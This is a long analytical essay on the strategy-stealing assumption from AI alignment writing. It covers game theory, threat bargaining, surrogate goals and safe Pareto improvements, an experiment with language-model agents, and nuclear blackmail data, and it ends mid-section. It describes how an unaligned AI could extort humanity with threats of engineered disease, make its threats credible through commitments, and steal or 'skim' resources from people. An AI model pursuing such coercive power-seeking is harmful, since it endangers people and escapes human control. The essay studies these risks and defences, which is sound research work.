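# Destructive and coercive strategies that a morally constrained coalition will not copy

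## What does it mean to copy a rival's strategy, and where does a moral coalition stop?

A morally constrained coalition is a group of people, states or AI systems that refuses certain ways of gaining power on moral grounds. A ruthless rival is a competitor that accepts no such limits, whatever its goals. People have long argued about whether the constrained side can compete, mostly in war, trade and politics. Since 2019, the question has also had a fairly precise form in writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them.

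Alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI systems, whose goals people do not share, control 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might hope that at least 99% of the long-run future then goes to things they like. This hope depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's name for the idea that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains similar flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources or power that the holder can decide how to use later.

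Flexibility matters because people do not know what they want from the next million years, and a hurried decision could be a bad one. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, has no such decision to make. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, people can take their time, because their own AI systems can gather money, land and computers as effectively as anyone else's while they put off deciding how to use them. Copying looks almost trivial for ordinary resource gathering, since the same investment works equally well whoever receives the profit. If the assumption fails, people lose influence by waiting. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI risk, observed that other projects would then look better, such as gaining a lead big enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or getting governments to agree to prevent it.

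The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games such as Gomoku, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy too. The word "stealing" is a little misleading, because nobody in the argument watches an opponent and imitates them. Christiano's version is hypothetical in the same way. The coalition uses whatever procedure the rival would have used to find its plan, and ideally finds an equally good plan at the same time. Literal imitation would often come too late, because if the rival's plan begins with wiping out the opposition, the coalition would not survive to copy it.

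### Taylor's theorem

The assumption is based on a result about unit-sum games by Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed total of 1 among the players, with nobody receiving less than zero. One player can therefore gain only if another loses, and no action can destroy any of the total. The division may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if the shares depend on which actions are chosen but not on who the players are, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares.

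Taylor's Theorem 2 concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows its opponents' policy, it has a policy that earns at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is.

The proof works as follows for 100 players, with 90 in the coalition and 10 in the rival group, so k is 10. The rival picks its ten actions by some policy, which may be random. The coalition splits into nine groups of ten, and each group independently draws its actions from that policy. All ten groups now behave in statistically identical ways, so under symmetrical rules they all expect the same share. The shares add up to 100%, so the rival expects 10% and the coalition 90%. The nine groups do not need to coordinate, which helps because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

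In Christiano's case the same reasoning gives 99 groups of humans facing one AI of equal size.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for coalitions whose size falls between two thresholds. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half the total, because 60% reaches the threshold for k = 2 but not the one for k = 3. A small game shows that no proof could guarantee more. Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays one dollar, and those who chose the rarer colour split the money. If a team of two always picks one red and one blue, the other three can do no better than split two against one. Suppose two of the three choose blue, making three blue choosers and two red. Each red chooser then collects $1.50, so the pair gains 50 cents and the trio loses 50 cents. When the payoffs are rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, the trio has 60%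 of the players but gets only 50% of the total.

Minorities have no comparable guarantee. Suppose each player names one of a hundred colours, and everyone who names the most popular colour shares the whole prize. If a majority privately agrees on a random colour, each outsider has a 1% chance of matching it and sharing the prize. Copying is a tool for majorities, so the argument appeals to people who expect most powerful actors to have decent values.

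The proof assumes symmetric players, but actual competitors differ in location, history and what they have to protect. Taylor noted that an "action" therefore has to mean a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan, and that it is far from obvious how to infer this from a rival's behaviour. The proof also assumes that players know the rival's policy, that nobody can destroy any of the total being divided, and that players are willing to take any action the rival takes. Taylor had no reason to list this last assumption, because players in a unit-sum game care only about their shares, and "plant wheat" and "poison the reservoir" are just labels for actions. A morally constrained coalition will copy the first but not the second, so the proof fails for it at the step that requires copying any action.

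### Which failures of the assumption concern scruples

Christiano himself listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was alignment. If people cannot build AI that does what they want, then building a very smart AI is a strategy open only to people who like whatever it happens to do. Others concern values that drift between generations, institutions that pursue their own agendas, and ideas that spread because they are easy to argue for. All of these would be problems even for a coalition with no scruples. Numbers 7, 8 and 11 on his list concern a coalition that rules out some strategies on moral grounds.

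Number 7 on the list is bargaining by threat. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless it receives an even split, and the 99% have no way to copy the threat. An entry higher up the list, on human fragility, explains why such threats could work. People need air, food and freedom from plague, and an AI that cares only about paperclips does not, so it could threaten to release an engineered disease. Christiano added that machines may also be vulnerable in ways people are not, since they depend on complicated infrastructure that an opponent could attack.

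Number 8 is recklessness. An actor that cares little whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that a careful actor avoids. A small actor also has more reason to take such risks than a large one, even if both value survival equally. Suppose a gamble adds ten percentage points to the gambler's share of the future but carries a 15% chance of destroying everything. A rival with 10% raises its expected share from 10% to 17% by taking it (0.85 × 20). A coalition with 90% would lower its expected share from 90% to 85% (0.85 × 100). Splitting into nine groups does not help the coalition here, because each group cares about what happens to the other eight. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed total.

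Number 11 is the loosest entry. It covers everything people care about besides long-run influence, including enjoying the present and how they get their resources. If a rival with 1% of resources devotes all of them to the long run while everyone else devotes a tenth of theirs, the rival supplies about 9% of the total effort. Scruples about means also belong under this number, but they work differently from spending on comfort. A coalition can decide to spend less and save more, but if it defrauded people to do so, it would no longer be the same coalition.

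Four kinds of strategy make up most of what such a coalition refuses, and they strain the theorem in different places.

Threats of mass harm violate the assumption that the total is fixed. Most of the threats at issue are compellent, meaning they are intended to make the target do something or give something up rather than deter it from acting. A coalition can refuse to extort and still promise to defend itself.

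Fraud moves resources from the honest to the dishonest and leaves the total roughly unchanged. Only the willingness condition fails, so fraud is the closest case to a pure measure of how much a moral coalition loses by having a scruple.

The two-sided version of the argument leaves out a third party, the unprotected people a rival could prey on. Suppose the coalition holds 70% of resources, a rival 10%, and people who cannot defend themselves 20%. If the rival takes everything those people have, it grows from one seventh of the coalition's strength to three sevenths without taking anything from the coalition. Whether a powerful actor would do this depends heavily on who could punish it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from a model in which a government strong enough to impose sanctions compels a superintelligent AI to cooperate with humans. Without sanctions,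 the AI always steals in a single encounter, because it can get what it wants without paying. When humans can flee, the AI may prefer "skimming", which means taking less and leaving people just enough to make them stay. It then chooses between one large theft and a stream of smaller ones, both of which earn it more than trade.

The last kind is the reckless use of an offense-dominant technology, meaning one that takes far fewer resources to attack with than to defend against. Engineered pathogens are the usual example. The coalition holds back partly for the sake of the victims and partly because an accident could reach everyone, including the coalition.

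### Three reasons for not copying

A coalition may fail to copy a strategy because nobody would believe its threat, because it has a rule against the act, or because the act destroys something it values. Discussions often conflate these reasons, which need different remedies.

Getting a rival to believe a threat is a problem of credibility, which strategists have studied for decades. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) describes three broad ways to make a commitment credible: reduce one's own freedom of action, change one's future payoffs, or manipulate the risk that things get out of hand. It also argues, contrary to a common view, that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as much as the opponent, or more. A suicidal threat can therefore work, and a coalition should not dismiss one on that ground alone. If disbelief were the only obstacle,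 the coalition could in principle overcome it, for instance with a machine that carries out the threat automatically.

Such a machine doesn't help a coalition whose rules forbid the threat. Philosophers call these rules deontological constraints, meaning that they bind even when breaking them would bring better results. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) counts them among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail, since a paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal where good agents are not. He treats this as a kind of alignment tax, the competitive disadvantage of having an AI with good aims. Most technical work tries to make it easier to give an AI the right values. This part of the tax comes from the content of those values, so a perfectly aligned AI would still face it.

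A coalition may also refuse to copy a strategy because it destroys value. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which Carlsmith lists separately from constraints. An agent with no rules could still decline such a strategy because the damage would outweigh the gains, but it would copy the strategy if the stakes were high enough, whereas a coalition with a firm rule against it would not. An agent that minds only the damage could also threaten a massacre it never expects to carry out, as long as the chance of having to is small enough. A rule against threatening massacres forbids that bluff too.

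All three reasons often apply to the same act. A government that exists to protect civilians would struggle to convince anyone that it would poison a city, its laws forbid doing so, and the poison would kill the kind of people it wants to save. But the rule against fraud is nearly all that stops an honest firm from committing it, because the firm's lies would be believable, probably more so than a crook's.

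Dai suggested that a rival might choose a method because it is repugnant, such as running its operations on large numbers of suffering digital minds so that no decent group would copy it. Christiano replied that he was not sure this is possible. There is some reason for his doubt, because if a humane method works as well, the coalition can use that instead. The rival gains only where cruelty is more efficient, which will vary from case to case.

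Carlsmith conceded to a questioner that a bad value system may also have constraints, in which case the handicap cancels out. The coalition loses influence only to the extent that its limits are stricter than its rival's. He also distinguishes all these cases from negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to sign a treaty. But a rival that profits from fraud prefers things as they are, so the coalition would have to pay it to stop or force it to.

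### One gain, or a gain every year

How much a refusal matters depends on what happens after the rival's first success. Suppose the rival starts with 1% and the coalition with 99%, and some forbidden trick doubles the rival's holdings once. The rival now has 2 units against 99, or about 2% of the total, so the coalition's share has fallen by only about one percentage point.

If the trick lets the rival's holdings grow 5% a year faster than the coalition's, the rival has the same 2% after 14 years and about 10% after 50. It draws level after about 94 years, because 1.05^94 is roughly 99, and after another 94 years the original shares are reversed. With an edge of 1% a year, drawing level takes about 460 years, which is a long time in politics but short in a discussion of the far future.

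A lasting advantage is a gain in relative power that persists or compounds after others have responded. If nobody closes the loophole, a rival can repeat any one-time trick and compound its gains, so a rival that starts at 1% overtakes the coalition after seven doublings. Defence, punishment or exclusion can limit the rival to a single gain. If they succeed completely, the coalition reaches parity, meaning that refusing to copy a strategy no longer lowers its expected share of influence.

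Generosity can likewise put the generous at a growing disadvantage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AI systems that care about human welfare to different degrees and decide how much of their resources to give to humans. Each would rather another gave, because a gift from any of them benefits all that care. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. If the systems also grow in proportion to what they keep, one AI that cares too little is enough to push the human share to or below a critical level in finite time. In the same model, competition among AIs for what humans can supply raises the human share. The decline also depends on proportional growth. If land, energy or some other scarce input capped everyone's expansion, keeping more might bring only a head start.

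Christiano used the distinction to ease one of the worries under number 11. He wrote that an AI that cares more about the long run than people do may get a one-time advantage, but the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing stay the same. Dai thought this too glib, since a single loss can still forfeit much of the future's potential value. Both points are valid, and which matters more depends on the size of the jump. Going from 1% to 2% is harmless, but the even split in Christiano's example of a threat would take the minority from 1% to 50% in one step, without any compounding.

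### Where the main writers stand

Christiano thinks the assumption is false if taken literally but still a good approximation. He offers it as a default to keep while looking for the ways it breaks. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, praised the list of failures but concluded from it that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and a poor use of anyone's time. They dispute few of the individual failures, but disagree about whether the assumption is still useful given all of them.

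Dai objects that the theory needs a fixed total, which the world does not have, because wars and accidents can destroy what everyone is competing for. He built a small two-player game in which the side that fears disaster more surrenders at the start. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, answered that if people had fully solved alignment, the contest would be close to unit-sum, with a few exceptions, for anyone who cares mainly about resources in the very long run. Dai replied that the exceptions matter even if nobody destroys anything, as long as one side can credibly threaten to and the other cannot.

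Carlsmith says the assumption "may well be false in important ways". He worries most about value systems devoted only to growth and consumption, which he calls locusts, and less about scruples. But he says the worry about scruples "comes up a lot", and that if pursuing good ends requires ruthlessness, the assumption is doubtful even without an exotic competitor.

None of these writers has quantified how much a coalition loses by refusing to copy such strategies on moral grounds. Christiano wrote that he had no strong view of how severe the problem of threats is, but that he could imagine it being a big deal.

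## What can a minority gain by threatening to destroy what everyone shares?

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes a minority with 1% of the property that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The other 99% cannot copy this threat, because hardly anyone would believe that they would destroy 99 units of their own property to destroy one unit of someone else's. How much the minority can gain is less clear, since a threat achieves little if the target doubts it or can live with the consequences.

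### Dai's button game

Wei Dai's two-player game is the simplest case in which the careful side loses. Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. A would rather win but would be fairly content if B won, while B cares only about its own victory.

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the prize, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, except that pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

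We can solve such a game by starting from the last decision. If A passes, B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by passing and nothing by surrendering, so B presses. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and surrendering is worth a certain 2, so A surrenders at the start.

Nobody presses the button, and the result is efficient in the economist's sense that no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other. But B gets the prize for certain, whereas two passes would have given each player an even chance. A gives up without being threatened, because it can predict what B would do with the button. Both players have the same button, but B has the advantage because only B finds losing to the other player as bad as ruin.

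The result changes if A values B's victory below 1.8, because A then prefers pressing to surrendering and accepts a 40% chance that both lose. It also changes if B places enough value on A's victory. If B values it at 2, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 to B, against 1.8 for pressing, so B passes. A does the same calculation and passes too, so neither risks both losing. B prefers passing whenever it values A's victory above 0.6, a fifth of the value it places on its own.

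The outcome also depends on how likely the button is to work. With the original payoffs, B presses only if it works more than half the time. If some defence cut the success rate from 60% to 45%, pressing would be worth 1.35 to B and passing 1.5, so A could safely pass and have an even chance of winning. At success rates above two thirds, A would press the button itself. A therefore surrenders only when the success rate is between a half and two thirds, a fairly narrow range for a game that people cite as a general objection.

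Going first helps A only because A can surrender in time. If B had the button first, B would press it, because A would otherwise pass and leave B with a coin flip worth 1.5. A's expected payoff would then be 1.2 instead of 2.

### How much the side with more to lose gives up

Dai's game has one winner, but Christiano's minority wants a split. The standard tool for predicting splits is the bargaining solution the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two sides divide a total of 1, and each has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

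Suppose that if the two sides fail to agree, the total is destroyed and neither gets any of it. The coalition also suffers a harm d, for instance because its people die, while the threatener suffers no such harm. The coalition's fallback is then −d and the threatener's is 0. If the coalition's share is x, the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks is (x + d)(1 − x), which is largest when x = (1 − d)/2. With d = 0, the split is even, as in Christiano's example. With d = 0.5, the coalition gets 25%.

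Cutting the coalition's loss from destruction, d, from 0.5 to 0.1 raises its share from 25% to 45%, even if nobody ever carries out the threat. Shelters, food stocks and distant backups would therefore recover part of their cost by getting the coalition a better bargain. Raising the threatener's own loss by the same amount has the same effect. If the threatener also loses c, the coalition's share becomes (1 − d + c)/2, so the split is even when both sides would lose equally.

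This formula does not depend on the coalition's size, because total destruction would leave both sides with nothing, whatever they owned before. That holds only if the threat covers everything. Suppose instead that the threatener can destroy a fraction f of all resources, that both sides would lose in proportion to what they own, and that there would be no further harm. Each side then keeps what would have survived, and they split the endangered part equally. A coalition that starts with share s ends with s(1 − f) + f/2. If it starts with 99%, it ends with 74.5% when half of all resources are at risk and 94.1% when a tenth are.

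The danger from the smaller threat depends mostly on whether the rival can repeat it. If the rival can endanger a tenth of everything each year, and the coalition does nothing in between, the coalition's share falls from 94.1% to 89.7% in the second year and to about 67% after ten. It approaches 50% but never drops below it, because as the rival's own share grows, the rival would lose more by carrying out the threat.

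The even split also depends on treating the coalition as a single bargainer. Suppose instead that 100 agents of equal size bargained separately, each could block a deal, and all would lose everything without one. Nash's solution would give each of them 1%, so the minority would gain nothing from its threat. It is unclear which model fits better, because a demand addressed to one government looks like a two-sided bargain, but a demand addressed to everyone on Earth may not. So 50% is better read as a benchmark than as a forecast.

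The fraction f also helps explain Dai's disagreement with Ryan Greenblatt about whether the contest would be nearly unit-sum once people had solved alignment. Greenblatt's example of an exception was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In effect, Greenblatt thinks f is small. If a rival can endanger only 1% of long-run resources, a coalition with 99% of them ends up with 98.5%.

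Dai's exceptions were war and a race to colonise space, which could use up much of the total. Greenblatt expected negotiation over such a race to be fairly easy, given the values he thinks the negotiators will have. Dai replied that easy negotiation doesn't make strategy-stealing work, because in his game the players reach an efficient outcome without fighting and the cautious player still loses.

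Dai is right about the logic, because a threat can change how the future is divided even if it is never carried out. But Greenblatt's claim is about quantities, and nobody in the exchange estimated how much of the future a small actor could put at risk. That amount probably shrinks as civilization spreads. A single weapon might endanger nearly everything while everyone lives on one planet, but little except vacuum decay could do so once people and machines have spread across many star systems. Such threats are therefore likely to be worth most early on, and a bargain struck then could fix the shares for a very long time. Solving alignment would not remove these threats, because an AI that faithfully serves its owner will also serve an owner who makes them.

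### Making the threat believable

So far the coalition has assumed that the other side would carry out its threat. Much of the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is about how people make such threats believable, and his main answer was that giving up options can make someone stronger. A LessWrong post titled *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* illustrates this with two people who parachute into unknown mountains and have to meet. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive. He announces where he is and stays there, and the other has to do all the climbing because he cannot argue back. Schelling noted that firms benefit similarly from using debt-collection agencies, because a firm that has handed over its debts cannot hear its debtors plead.

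Schelling also explained why Christiano's minority has a harder task than someone defending what they already hold. If I park my car across your road, you have to decide whether to crash into it. Threatening to ram me won't do much to make me move, because you would still have to choose to do it. In Schelling's words, "You have to arrange to have to collide unless I move." A compellent threat therefore needs something like an automatic trigger that its owner cannot switch off. It also needs a believable promise, because, as Schelling pointed out, threatening massive destruction deters an enemy only if the enemy expects to be spared for complying. If the minority keeps its doomsday device after receiving half the world, the majority has little reason to think that giving in would prevent further demands.

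AI systems may find both the threat and the promise easier to arrange. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues expect that if AI systems can inspect each other's code, aggressive commitments will become more credible and hence more attractive, though cooperative ones will also become easier to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes how this could go wrong. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and because checking takes time, each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own. Each could include an escape clause that drops its demand if the other has already committed, but this would give the other a reason to commit first, so both have a reason to leave the clause out.

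### When a threat pays, and what refusal can do

Suppose the target gives in with probability p. The threat is worth making if p times the gain exceeds (1 − p) times the threatener's loss from carrying it out. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2, the target has to give in more than one time in six, so the threat can be worth making even if most targets refuse.

Under the same condition, the smallest actors have the most reason to threaten to destroy everything. Suppose an actor holds 1% of the world, demands half, and cares only about its share. It would gain 49 points if the others yielded and lose 1 point if it carried out the threat, so it needs just over a 2% chance that they will yield. In general, that chance must exceed twice the actor's current share, which means 20% for an actor with 10% and 80% for one with 40%. The threatener's size therefore matters a great deal here, although the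 coalition's size dropped out of the bargaining formula.

The coalition's obvious answer is to lower p. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a man whose blackmailer knows an embarrassing secret. Once she has made her demand, paying is the sensible choice, because refusing and exposing her would hurt them both. She makes the demand because she knows this. If she knew that he would expose her regardless of the harm to himself, she would leave him alone. Few people can make themselves that stubborn at will, but Schelling observed that a law can protect potential victims if its penalty for paying blackmail is severe and certain enough.

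Refusal deters threateners who would lose something by carrying out their threat. If carrying it out would lose them 2 and the target never yields, they gain nothing from the threat and lose 2. But if they would lose nothing, even a tiny chance that the target will yield makes the threat worth trying, and no coalition can convince everyone that it would never yield. When the coalition does refuse, such a threatener has no reason to hold back, and the resources the coalition refused to hand over are destroyed.

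It is worse still if the threatener benefits from following through. A gang that burns down one shop may then collect payments from the rest of the street, so it can gain from the threat even when the first shopkeeper is certain to refuse. Most of the evidence on how often real threateners behave this way comes from ransoms and nuclear crises. The coalition could try to deter the threatener by promising retaliation, but threatening back raises moral problems of its own. Otherwise it has to stop the threatener from acting or make sure that the act does little damage.

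### Giving the threatener a harmless target

One proposal tries to reduce the damage without otherwise changing the bargain. It would give an AI an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, so that people who want to threaten the AI will threaten that goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

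In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her values so that she strongly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob can then demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If Alice pays, she is no better off for having changed her values. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

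Baumann's conditions for this to work are demanding. The new goal has to be rare enough not to interfere with ordinary life, which is why the sphere has such an odd size. Bob must not be able to harm both goals with one act. He also has to believe that Alice's values have really changed, although she has a strong reason to hide the change once she has made it. Finally, the change should make threats neither more nor less attractive to him. If it makes them less attractive, he may punish Alice for it, and he would aim the punishment at her life, because that is all she cares about while she is deciding whether to change.

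The last condition is hard to meet when Bob knows things that Alice does not. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much he would lose, for example in reputation, by carrying out each kind of threat. Suppose the average loss is the same for killing and sphere-making, but individual losses vary. Roughly half of threateners would then still lose less by killing. Alice could choose a surrogate that threateners lose less by attacking, but this encourages threats. If a successful threat gains Bob 10, reducing his loss from 2 to 1 makes threatening worthwhile once Alice yields more than one time in eleven, instead of one in six.

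Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this holds however the parties would have bargained, so they don't need to estimate anyone's chances. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two invented countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. Either way, the commission will want an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both countries demand the desert with their armies, they fight a devastating war.

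The two parliaments can do better by instructing their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, so neither country can cheat by arming alone. The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, and presumably make the same demands they would have made with armies. A commission that would have yielded still yields, and if both would have insisted, their leaders arrive in the desert without armies and no war follows.

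The argument, which Oesterheld and Conitzer qualify with "presumably", assumes that the commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are reasonable for careful delegates, but less obviously true of a commission that knows the war is imaginary.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give payoffs for a similar scheme in Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If they crash, each gets −9. If only one swerves, the swerver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. Their version also lets the second driver concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, so the second driver would never choose it.

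The drivers agree beforehand to replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. A crash now gives each driver −2, a lone swerver gets 3, two swervers get 4 each, and a lone darer still gets 5. All payoffs change by the same rule, so neither driver has a reason to play differently, and nobody can end up worse off. Part of the money comes from the option that looked useless: when the first driver would have dared and the second swerved, the second concedes instead, and the first hands the second 3 of the 8. A crash is still possible, because the drivers produce the −2 by holding a lottery between crashing and both swerving, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash.

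To see how often such agreements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable. It also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because the players could then argue over how to divide the gains.

### What these agreements leave unsolved

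Safe Pareto improvements of this sort do not reduce the threatener's bargaining power. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals do not prevent an extortionist from taking resources or using them to gain more power. In the bargaining formula, an AI with a surrogate goal still acts as if it would lose d from destruction. With d = 0.5, the coalition still gets 25%, short of parity, whereas real protection that cut d to 0.1 would raise its share to 45%. Surrogate goals do protect the world when the two sides misjudge each other and someone carries out a threat.

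The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands 50% for its values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes adding a "renegotiation" step, in which programs that would otherwise end in conflict move to an outcome that is better for both. In the Center's example, both AIs make the same demands as before, but if they fail to agree, they fight for control without doomsday devices, and the ruthless side may well win.

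The weaker party may also have reason to refuse. An AI that expects a conflict to be harmless may demand more than it otherwise would, much as people with insurance take more risks. In the Center's example, an AI demands 60% because it expects the agreement to be available, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that the other side would not take part. The other side would want proof that this has not happened, and it is still unclear what proof would be enough. Safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a useful surrogate goal. If developers strictly forbade it to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed the humans, it could never get that approval.

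*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can behave as the theory requires. Its 101 scenarios each pair an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats.

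Simply telling the models to adopt the goal worked badly. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked best at making responses to money-burning threats match responses to ordinary ones. A three-step method worked almost as well. One prompt checks for a money-burning threat, a second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version, without any sign that the original threat was harmless.

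The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations, where money might burn without a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models. It did poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable answers.

These results come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Some of the models also seemed inclined never to give in to threats, so the researchers adjusted their prompts to get more varied behaviour. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as "or I'll bake pineapple pizzas", until the researchers instructed them not to. A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no threatener, so it measured how the target responds to a threat to burn money, but not whether anyone would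 choose that threat over a more harmful one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has started work on a different set of tests. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to look for models that endorse commitments that would later rule out a safe Pareto improvement, such as irreversible demands made without considering the alternatives. The Center plans to begin with ordinary chats and then test negotiations between AI agents, where a model could also be the one making threats.

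## Have threats and extortion paid in practice?

Nuclear weapons come closest to the threat in Christiano's example, because a government that has them can threaten more damage than any victim could bear. If threats of mass harm reliably won concessions, the pattern should appear in eighty years of nuclear history. Two studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* looked for it and reached opposite conclusions.

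### Counting nuclear threats

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) compares how often compellent threats succeeded for states with and without nuclear weapons. It covers 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, each demanding that another state change the status quo or face military force. Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. Even nuclear states threatening a target without nuclear weapons succeeded only 16% of the time, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book.

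Sechser and Fuhrmann use Kashmir to explain this. Pakistan could not take Kashmir with nuclear weapons, because using them would kill people Pakistan regards as kin and make some of the land uninhabitable. It could threaten to destroy New Delhi unless India handed Kashmir over. But Pakistan has lived without Kashmir for decades, and carrying out the threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps military intervention. India can see that Kashmir is not worth those consequences to Pakistan, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

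The explanation works for governments with a lot to lose, but it is less reassuring about Christiano's minority, which would lose only its own 1% by carrying out its threat.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied crises instead of threats. He argues that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can let a crisis become more dangerous before it backs down. He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the standoff after the 2001 attack on India's parliament. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53% of the time, compared with 15% for states with the smaller one.

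| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 210 compellent threats | 20 crises between nuclear states |
| Comparison | Nuclear states and other states | Larger and smaller arsenals |
| Success | The target gives in to a demand | The state achieves its basic goals |
| Success rates | 20% and 32% | 53% and 15% |

The two results are compatible, because the studies compare different states and count different things as success. A state can achieve its goals in a crisis without gaining anything. For example, Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory, although the United States only helped Taiwan keep what it had. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that many of the victories he counts are of this kind. They also compare the record of the side with more weapons, which won only ten of the 20 crises, to a coin flip. Kroenig showed in *Debating the Benefits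 of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that this comparison is unfair. Many crises end with neither side getting what it wanted, so a side that wins half the time can still do much better than its opponent.

Kroenig also doubts that anyone can separate defending the status quo so neatly from trying to change it. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States was defending the status quo if that means the situation before Soviet missiles reached Cuba, and trying to change it if that means the situation afterwards. He has a point about Cuba, but other cases are clearer, such as a demand for Kashmir, which is an attempt to change the status quo.

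Both data sets have drawn criticism. In an earlier post in the same debate, Kroenig (2013) complained that almost nothing predicts success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and that some of their statistical models even favour militarily weaker states. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that weak states have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as building a reputation. That explains why strong states' threats fail but not why weak states' threats would do better. Kroenig's own result also looks fragile, because Higgins et al. found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that it depends heavily on how one codes the crises and which statistical model one chooses.

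### How often states try, and how often the threat is nuclear

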